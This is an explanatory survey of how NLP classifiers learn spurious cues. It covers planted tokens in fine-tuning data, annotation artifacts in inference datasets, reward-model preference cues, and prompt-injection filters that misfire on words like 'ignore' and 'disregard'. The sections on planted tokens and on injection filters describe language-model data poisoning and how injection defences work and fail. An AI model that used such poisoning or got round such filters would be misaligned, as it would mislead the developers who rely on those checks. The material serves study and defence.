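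Before testing any salience method, the researchers checked that the models used the cue. On test texts where the cue set the label, BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of network) scored at least 99.7%, while control models trained without the cue scored 50%. Results were very similar when the cue always contradicted the text's original label, so the cue could completely override the content. Average accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by no more than 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

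The experimenters then measured precision, the share of planted tokens among a method's top-ranked words. They looked at the top word for a single-token cue and the top two for the others. A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue can mean that the method consistently finds one token and misses the other. These are the results for BERT on short film reviews:

| Salience method | How it scores a word | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
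|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | Sensitivity of the output to small changes in the word's vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | Effect of hiding the word, estimated by hiding random sets of words | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | Sensitivity added up along a path from a blank text to the real one | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | The gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

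Gradient length worked best for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it as too crude because it doesn't show which label a word supports. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Gradient length did poorly on the LSTM, where gradient times input found all the single-token cues but had a precision of only 0.35 on one of the two-token cues.

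Each result comes from a single training run, and Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two labels. Even so, a developer shouldn't conclude that a model ignores a name just because a salience method doesn't highlight it. It is safer to plant a similar cue in a model of the same type and check whether the method highlights it.

### When a model prefers the cue to the real rule

In these experiments, the models learned the cue because it was useful and easy to detect. Two older studies tested how the difficulty of a cue and of the real rule affects which one a model learns.

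Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, began with training sets where the cue and the real rule always agreed, so a model could use either. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the examples with counterexamples, in which the cue was present but the rule did not hold, and recorded how many the model needed before it stopped following the cue.

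They also measured how easy each feature was to extract, using its description length. This is the total number of bits needed to send someone a list of which texts have the feature, when the recipient already has the texts and trains a classifier to predict the list as it arrives. The sooner the classifier predicts well, the fewer bits the rest of the list takes, so a low description length means that the feature is easy to extract.

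In one test, an LSTM read sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the real rule was equally easy (the presence of the number 1), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the real rule was that the first number equals the last, the rule's description length was about 398,000 bits, compared with 370 for the cue, and the network kept following the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

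Lovering and colleagues repeated the test on pretrained models, which had to judge whether simple English sentences were grammatical. They used 20 sets of sentences. In one set, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The cue was a singular noun just before the verb, here "lawyer". Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but leaves the cue in place.

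The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. BERT and T5 scored above 99% on every rule when they trained on it without a competing cue, so they were able to learn the rules and failed because they relied on the cue instead. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, the models used the rule even if the cue predicted every training label.

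Lovering and colleagues did not manipulate how easily a pretrained model could extract a feature, so they don't claim that ease of extraction causes the model's preference. The correlation still suggests that no fixed number of corrective examples will be enough to repair every cue.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more pretraining changes a model's preference between linguistic and surface rules. They wrote 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic rules with one of five surface rules. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a", while negative sentences had neither property. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. A score of 1 meant the model consistently followed the linguistic rule, and −1 meant it consistently followed the surface rule.

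They gave these tasks to 13 RoBERTa models. Twelve were new, with three each pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The public version was pretrained on about 30 billion. Most of the models could learn either rule when it was the only one that fitted the data, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the linguistic rules. When both rules fitted the data, the 12 new models mostly chose the surface rule. Only the public version favoured the linguistic rule with any consistency, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

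Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones that followed only the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalised titles, the public version needed 10 such sentences out of 10,000.

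The type of cue also mattered. The models often did not use sentence length even when it predicted every label, but they relied heavily on capitalisation. The public version usually did not use the presence of "the", even in tasks where it predicted every label. Pretraining can therefore protect a model from some surface words. However, the real rules in these tasks were fairly simple, and Warstadt and colleagues expect that a model would need more data before it relied mainly on the combination of grammar and world knowledge involved in inference. They also used smaller networks with the smaller datasets, so the amount of text may not be the only cause of the trend.

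A later study of small language models, *Mini Minds* (2023), used 11 of these tasks and found a similar gap. Its models scored higher in nearly every category when the training data fit only one rule than when it fit two.

### Larger models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that planted words still mislead many of today's models. These models are much larger and had far more pretraining, which the results above suggested might prevent the problem.

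In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted single tokens in the data used to fine-tune large language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing power by freezing a model's original weights and training small matrices added to them. Their summary gives the predictions for 25,000 texts when the planted token was a date. The base model put 14,003 texts in class 0, compared with 24,686 for a model trained with the date tied to class 0 and 512 for one trained with the date tied to class 1. They had modified every training sample, far more than the 72 reviews that misled GPT-2. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* reports that one token can also dominate the predictions of LLaMA-3, OpenELM and Snowflake Arctic models on film reviews, financial texts, biographies and commonsense questions.

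Giving the fine-tuning more capacity doesn't reliably reduce reliance on a planted cue. In LoRA, a higher rank adds trainable weights and lets the added matrices change the model in more independent directions. Mateos Salles found that a higher rank increased reliance on the cue when the planting was light, but reduced it when the planting was heavy.

The fault also appears outside LoRA's usual setting of labelled texts. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning: training on model answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on single answers marked good or bad. They planted correlations at 10% and 90%, and performance was often, but not always, worse at 90%.

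A planted cue can be a position instead of a word. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) rearranged a multiple-choice dataset so that option C was correct in 75% of the training questions, then trained a model that reasons through internal vectors instead of written steps. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly, but the share of its wrong answers that were C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. The model used the cue mainly on questions it couldn't otherwise answer.

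*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used a topic as its cue. It selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Llama 3 8B Instruct was less accurate when trained on these reviews than when trained without the correlation. Adding an instruction to rely on the cue during training, then removing it for testing, recovered most of the lost accuracy. This method changes training, so it is not a patch for a finished classifier.

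A model can also pick up a cue from its prompt without any change to its weights. Developers often show a language model a few labelled examples and ask it to label the next text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which large language models tended to use spurious correlations in such examples. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search for irrelevant text that can also steer a model's answers when added to its prompt. The search succeeded on models with between 0.8 billion and 27 billion parameters. The experimenters picked the texts that had the largest effect, so the result shows that the models have this weakness but not that a typical irrelevant sentence would trigger it.

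Scale therefore helps in one respect, because more pretraining makes a model more likely to prefer a linguistic rule over a surface one, but it doesn't make the model immune. The newer experiments differ from the GPT-2 study in task, dose and training method, so they don't show whether an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 72 reviews to start relying on an actor's name.

### Where planted cues differ from natural ones

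Even an invented word may not be a neutral cue. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) measured the effect of a newly trained token on models whose weights were frozen. An ordinary English label in the prompt multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over its alternative by at least 55. The new token multiplied those odds by 2 to 5 on Qwen models and had no effect on Gemma. On OLMo, any one-word prompt had much the same effect, including the word "thing". An experimenter who tested only the invented word might have credited it with an effect that any word would produce, so an ordinary, unrelated word is worth testing too.

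Models may also handle an invented word more crudely than an ordinary one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models to associate a new token with misaligned behaviour, then tested prompts that negated the token. No model interpreted the negation correctly and avoided the behaviour entirely. The token's presence mattered more than whether the prompt negated it. A patch that detects one token might therefore do well in such an experiment but fail on a natural word whose effect depends on its context.

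Planted cues are easier to find, too. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an audit to find spurious features in data about which texts people prefer. To test it, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. Ranking jokes by the mark alone would put a popular joke above an unpopular one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Among jokes that all had the mark, or all lacked it, the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

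The audit's statistical tests flagged both measures that Spangher and colleagues wrote to track the footnote mark, including one disguised as a judgement of comic craft. But they flagged only 6 of the 68 other measures that the audit classed as spurious. Identifying the other 62 required a language model to judge whether each measure had anything to do with a joke's quality. This supports Eisenstein's point that statistics alone can't identify a spurious feature. The experiment tested only the audit and didn't measure whether a trained model relied on the mark.

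A planted word also sits in one place, where a developer can mask or swap it, whereas removing a formal tone or frequent short sentences would mean rewriting the whole text. Bastings and colleagues chose single words and pairs partly because highlights can display them, and they doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical pattern from a dozen highlighted texts. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of actors' names to a few attention heads, but say that models may not process other cues the same way.

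Planted cues differ from natural ones mainly in that they are usually irrelevant to the task by design, whereas many natural cues are relevant. Joshi and colleagues compared irrelevant and relevant cues by training small LSTMs on artificial data. One cue was irrelevant to the label, like a director's name, and the other was necessary but not sufficient for predicting it, like "not". As the experimenters weakened each cue's correlation with the label, the irrelevant cue became harder to recover from the network's vectors, but the necessary one stayed easy to recover. Removing a planted name is therefore weak evidence that the same method will correct a model's excessive reliance on negation.

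## Tests for cues learned from ordinary datasets

When nobody has planted a cue, researchers have no control model trained without it and no record of its true effect. They must first find candidate cues, then test whether a trained classifier uses them. They developed many of their methods on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false (neutral).

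### Hiding half of the input

In natural language inference, the label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, it correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

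The clues came from the crowdworkers, who received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They negated the premise to write contradictions, added a reason or purpose to write neutral hypotheses, and replaced a specific word such as "guitar" with a general one such as "instrument" to write entailments. The three hypotheses about the dogs come from SNLI's instructions to workers, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in that dataset. Length is also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

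These habits persist beyond the early datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis also succeed on data written by language models. Classifiers trained on such data did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so language models may share patterns of their own. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model still associates "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction.

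A high score on half the input shows that the dataset contains cues, but not that a classifier given both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and the best scores on one MultiNLI test set were 87.6% and 64.1%. Reliance on the cues would produce such gaps, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger state their objection to inferring reliance in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*.

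A model that never saw the easy examples might not learn the facts they contain, such as that a dog is an animal. Deleting them can also create new cues. If the contradictions that contain "no" were deleted, most of the remaining examples with that word would be neutral or entailed, and "no" would become a cue for those labels.

### Sentences that defeat word overlap

A more direct test uses sentences on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They also considered two narrower versions, in which those words form an unbroken run or a complete grammatical unit in the premise. All three shortcuts work well on MultiNLI, where far more examples support them than contradict them.

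| What the premise contains | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MultiNLI examples for and against | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the words of the hypothesis | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 and 261 | 16% |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 1,274 and 72 | 4% |
| The hypothesis as a complete unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 1,004 and 58 | 16% |

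The last column comes from HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, and BERT scored at least 95% on these pairs for each shortcut. On the other half, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, although its accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI test set was 84%.

BERT may have learned little about word order even from the 261 counterexamples in MultiNLI. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label these correctly by learning a second cue, that a negation in only the premise means contradiction.

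Joshi and colleagues' comparison suggested that unfamiliar grammar explains part of the low scores on HANS. McCoy and colleagues had tried to limit this problem. For constructions that depend on the verb, they chose verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI. The crowdworkers they tested found HANS hard and averaged 76%, but did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%). Nearly all of BERT's errors went in one direction, which difficult grammar alone would not explain.

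RoBERTa does better than BERT with the same training data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and tested it on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. On the broad overlap pairs, RoBERTa averaged 80.5% and BERT averaged 9.5%. But RoBERTa averaged only 30.2% on unbroken runs and 40.7% on complete units. A developer who tested only swapped subjects and objects could conclude that RoBERTa had largely overcome the problem.

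### Comparing datasets to find unknown cues

HANS can only reveal shortcuts that someone has already thought of. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate the search for suspicious words in three steps:

1. Rank words by their average attention weight in the final layer of a BERT classifier, with a penalty for rare words.
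2. Apply the same classifier to a second dataset for the same task, and keep the words that rank much higher on the first. "Great" should matter everywhere, but "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.
3. Replace each remaining word with near-synonyms, and keep the words for which this changes the classifier's accuracy.

The third step is needed because a genuine cue can also be specific to one subject. "Delicious" matters in restaurant reviews but rarely appears in film reviews, so the second step alone would flag it. To check the results, Wang and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that the crowdworkers judged spurious.

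| After step | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | Amazon kitchen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| 2. Second dataset | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| 3. Synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

The method worked best on kitchen reviews, where it mainly found brand names and words for utensils. Two thirds of the words it flagged in film reviews were false alarms, so masking the whole list would remove many words that carry opinions.

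The synonym step comes close to testing whether the classifier relies on a word, but a synonym can also change other features of the text, such as its grammar. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. The new text contained the phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", so the classifier may have been responding to the broken grammar.

Ravuru and Srivastava object that comparing two datasets can expose a cue only if the second dataset lacks it, and that datasets made with similar instructions often share their cues. Negation words predict contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so comparing these datasets would make negation look like a genuine feature.

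### Writing cues as code and editing them out

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, needs neither a second dataset nor a list of suspected cues. On MultiNLI it worked as follows:

1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
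2. **Filter.** After corrections to the code and the removal of duplicates, 172 of 625 suggestions remained. Statistical tests looked for patterns associated with a label in 70% of the examples and then repeated the check on the other 30%. The ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision went forward.
3. **Screen.** The next check used examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it predicts. If the classifier gave them the predicted label more often than it did examples without the cue, the cue passed.
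4. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new text without seeing the intended answer.

The last stage then measures how the edit affects the classifier:

change = p(predicted label | edited text) − p(predicted label | original text)

Here the predicted label is the label the cue predicts. A cue counts as used if the probability of that label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

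The filter measures association by the odds ratio. For example, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, so the odds of contradiction for these pairs were 0.53/0.47 = 1.13. The odds ratio was 2.86, so the odds for the other pairs were about 0.39, which means about 28% of them were contradictions.

All ten cues passed the screen for both models. After the editing stage, nine counted as used by BERT and six by RoBERTa, and the result was the same in each of three training runs. The table shows five of the cues.

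| Cue | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Change for BERT, in points | Counts as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
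| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a cue's correlation poorly predicted the size of its effect. Sharing more than two words had an odds ratio of only 3.49 but produced the largest change, while the cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models.

That failure leaves open whether the models use the "always" and "never" pattern, although Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the small effect as a sign that they ignore it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the cues that passed. But the pattern is rare, and the test had only 27 distinct edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate a statistical power of 0.34, so a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time, and the strict threshold of 0.01 makes detection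 even less likely. With the same average effect and spread, about 72 pairs would have been enough to pass.

The evidence for a difference between the models is stronger, because both received the same edited texts and the three cues that only BERT used had effects of less than 3 points on RoBERTa. A developer therefore can't assume that a patch for one model should target every cue that another model uses.

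### What an edit changes besides the cue

These conclusions depend on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from a dataset of online comments, and judged that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. Five of the six label errors were in MultiNLI, where some edits softened the meaning, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". Any good classifier should give a softer contradiction a lower probability of contradiction, so these edits make reliance on the cue look greater than it is.

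Other edits could make it look smaller. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o removed "neither" and "no one" from the hypothesis and wrote that temples "cannot" take a certain form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counted the edited hypothesis as having no negation. A classifier that responds to negation in general would still respond to "cannot".

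The same edit removed four cues, and the whole change in probability was attributed to each of them, as it was whenever a text contained several cues. Ravuru and Srivastava accept that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each cue contributes by itself, though the "cannot" example shows that this holds only for the cue exactly as the code defines it.

Overlap between cues matters even more in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, but the same edits could also remove insults or ethnic terms, so the religious keywords may not account for the whole drop. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time and kept the others, nine of the ten cues still passed the test for BERT, and only interjections failed.

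### Why the sentiment words did not count

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, the short sentences of SST-2 and the much longer reviews of IMDB. The filter selected ten patterns from each, all of them opinion words or phrases such as "terrible" and "superb". Five patterns in SST-2 and eight in IMDB occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none counted as used by the model. Removing them changed the probability by an average of only 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB.

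Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result and present it as evidence that the test works. Opinion words predict the label because they express what the task measures, so a test for spurious cues should not flag them. This is useful because a developer who relied on the odds ratios alone might have deleted "terrible" from every review.

But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because every edit had to preserve the sentiment. Suppose a classifier only adds up word weights, and gives −3 to both "terrible" and "dreadful". Replacing one with the other leaves the score unchanged, even though the classifier relies entirely on such words. The instructions to GPT-4o ruled out simple synonyms, but a rewritten review still has to express the same opinion. The test therefore measures whether the classifier needs that particular wording when other evidence for the same label is present.

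Long reviews make an effect even harder to see. IMDB reviews average 231 words, many of which may point to the same label. UNMASK also measures probabilities, which barely change when a classifier is already confident, as in the earlier example of the glowing review.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that BERT does use opinion words. The eight IMDB patterns had passed the earlier screen, so BERT tended to predict the label they indicated even in reviews with the opposite label. Erasing the matching directions from its activations cut its accuracy by about 20 points. Planting an actor's name in the same reviews would be a better check of the test. If UNMASK flagged the name but not "terrible", the absence of opinion words from its results would be more informative.

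In the online comments, by contrast, an insult such as "idiot" is evidence of toxicity, much as "terrible" is evidence of a bad review. Removing derogatory words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect for any cue in that dataset. If the edited comments are still toxic, as the human audit suggests, BERT is failing to recognise toxicity without an obvious insult, and masking insults would make that worse. The test can show that a classifier depends too much on certain wording, but someone who understands the task has to decide whether a patch should remove the cue or teach the classifier to use other evidence as well.

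### Cues in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers and is usually trained on examples of which answers people prefer. Each benchmark example pairs a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one, so they could use UNMASK to look for surface patterns that separate the two.

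| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | More common in | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen answers | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | An offer to help solve the problem step by step | Chosen answers | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answers | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen answers | 2.83 |

These patterns are correlations in a benchmark, and the experiment didn't test any reward model. Some may reflect good judgement. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was a refusal in reply to a prompt about personal information, where refusing may well be right. A reward model that preferred every apologetic answer would be flawed, but finding out whether a particular model does this would require testing it on edited answers.

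None of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter in the part of the benchmark that tests precise instruction-following. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this part has no surface cues or only cues that their rules can't express.

### When the cue is a style of writing

UNMASK finds only cues that can be expressed in a line of code. It can count words and compare lengths, but it misses a tone or style spread across a whole text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports such a cue in a widely used corpus of real and fake news. All 21,417 real articles came from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore get nearly every label right by recognising the publisher, without assessing whether a story is true.

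Some of the spurious cues were easy to find. Real and fake articles shared no values in the subject field, so a classifier given only that field made no mistakes. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. In a naive test set, 19.4% of the articles were exact copies of training articles.

Verma removed all three and trained simple classifiers on weighted counts of words and word pairs. The best still reached 99.1% accuracy. A similar classifier had an F1 score of 0.981, which combines the share of fake articles it caught with the share of articles it flagged that were fake. Removing the 1,000 most heavily weighted words from its vocabulary lowered the score only to 0.926. Those words included "said" and weekday names, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages. A patch that masked any one of them would have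 had almost no effect.

A more capable model didn't solve the problem. Verma trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, and the best word-count classifier on articles about some subjects and tested them on articles about others, keeping the share of fake articles the same as in the ordinary test. The word-count classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.943, while DistilBERT's fell from 0.999 to 0.689. Part of DistilBERT's drop came from a badly placed threshold, since the model still ranked a random fake article above a random real one 97% of the time. Its F1 on validation articles from the training subjects was 0.9995, so ordinary validation did not reveal the failure.

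Verma then tested the models on LIAR, another dataset, which contains political statements rated by fact-checkers. The models ranked a false statement above a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and none was as accurate as a rule that called every statement true. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while the news articles average 415, so the change in length may explain some of the drop. Verma recommends collecting true and false articles from the same outlet to separate truth from publisher, for example by including stories that the outlet later corrected or retracted.

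## Safety filters that react to trigger words

A safety filter that relies on a spurious cue can block a harmless request, whereas a film-review classifier that does so assigns a wrong label. Many safety filters look for prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Such attacks often tell the model to set aside its earlier instructions, so words like "ignore" and "override" are common in the training examples labelled as attacks. These words are also common in software manuals, which explain how to ignore white space or override a default setting.

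Developers defend chat models against prompt attacks in two ways. They can add a separate filter, a classifier that reads each prompt first and blocks those it labels as attacks, or they can fine-tune the chat model itself to refuse or disregard injected instructions. A developer can patch or replace the filter without changing the chat model, but fine-tuning alters the weights the model also uses to answer ordinary questions.

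### Adding and removing trigger words

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested both kinds of defence on harmless prompts. Their design compares three versions of each prompt: the original, one with an added trigger word, and one with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If false refusals rise only in the second version, the cause is the trigger word rather than the addition of a technical term. They report that one trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, while the random terms have no such effect.

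The published figures support a weaker claim, because they include no results for the neutral terms and the 50% comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. The filter LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of several thousand ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 other harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words. The two sets may also differ in subject and style, so the gap doesn't measure reliance on the words alone.

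A second test gives more direct evidence, because Li and colleagues removed the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
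| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

ProtectAIv2 relied most on the trigger words, since removing them cut its false alarms by 30 points. Removing them cut LakeraGuard's false alarms by only 11 points, so most of its false alarms on these prompts must have another cause, perhaps the prompts' technical subject matter. Masking trigger words would help ProtectAIv2 a great deal, but LakeraGuard would still block nearly half of these prompts. Deepset flagged most harmless prompts with or without the words. This test is imperfect because deleting a word can change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar.

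The fine-tuned chat models reacted less to trigger words than separate filters did. Li and colleagues asked the models to judge whether each prompt was an injection. Llama 3 flagged 7.1% of the prompts with trigger words before any defence training, 12.4% after training with a method called StruQ, and 15.9% after training with another called SecAlign. For Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign lowered it to zero. Li and colleagues claim increases of 40 to 50% for both kinds of defence, but only the separate filters showed increases that large. Judging a prompt is a different task from answering it, so these figures don't show how often the chat models would refuse the same requests in use.

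### More trigger words, more false alarms

The 113 prompts come from NotInject, a dataset of harmless prompts that a language model wrote around words common in attacks. The dataset has three sets of equal size, whose prompts contain one, two and three trigger words respectively. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight filters on all three sets in *Safety Reconstructed*. These filters mostly screen for harmful content in general and don't specialise in injection. The table gives the number of false alarms per 113 prompts.

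| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian's rate rises from 1.8% to 10.6%, as one would expect if each trigger word pushed its score towards "unsafe". The increases for the other filters are small enough that chance could explain them. The three sets contain different prompts, so the trend is weaker evidence than a rise from adding words to the same prompt would be.

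LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own filter, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can predict them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It assigns the label under which the hidden words are easier to predict. Since any word in the text can affect this comparison, a single suspicious word should have less influence than it does in most filters, which predict a label directly from the text.

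The NotInject results don't show that this design is the reason for the zeros. ShieldGemma also scored zero, although it predicts a verdict in the usual way. Two of its three versions had average F1 scores of only about 36 out of 100 on other safety benchmarks, so it may flag very little. Lek and colleagues built a version of LLaDA-Guard that predicts the verdict directly, which would have been the natural comparison, but they give no NotInject results for it.

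A filter that raises no false alarms on NotInject can still react to alarming words elsewhere. LLaDA-Guard flagged about 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a set of requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23%, though it raised at most three false alarms on any NotInject set. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems they still have to reduce in their own filter.

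### Reading the trigger words from a model's weights

Tests like these infer a filter's cues from its answers, but in a linear model, anyone can read the cues from the weights. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a linear model on about 27,000 prompts, roughly half of them injections. The model multiplies the weight of each word or word pair by a number that is larger when the term is frequent in the prompt and rare elsewhere, then adds up the results.

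The highest weights for "injection" belong to very common words such as "the" and "you", which say little about what an attack is. Next comes a cluster of words about security and instructions:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 |
| internal | 5.83 |
| disregard | 5.18 |
| system | 5.11 |
| guidelines | 5.03 |
| directives | 4.86 |
| instructions | 4.53 |
| hidden | 4.06 |

Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on security, instructions and related topics from public datasets to see whether the trigger words also occur in harmless text. Words like "disregard" and "instructions" appeared in 22.7% of them, and words like "system" and "tool" in 39.2%. The model gave an injection probability of 0.85 to a defensive request for help writing a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a chat model) that would resist hijacking.

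Shire and Kim also trained two transformers on the same data and tested all three models on another 600 harmless prompts, which they wrote to resemble attacks. The last three columns of the table show false alarms.

| Model | F1 on the ordinary test | Ordinary harmless prompts | Collected security-related prompts | Written lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
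| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

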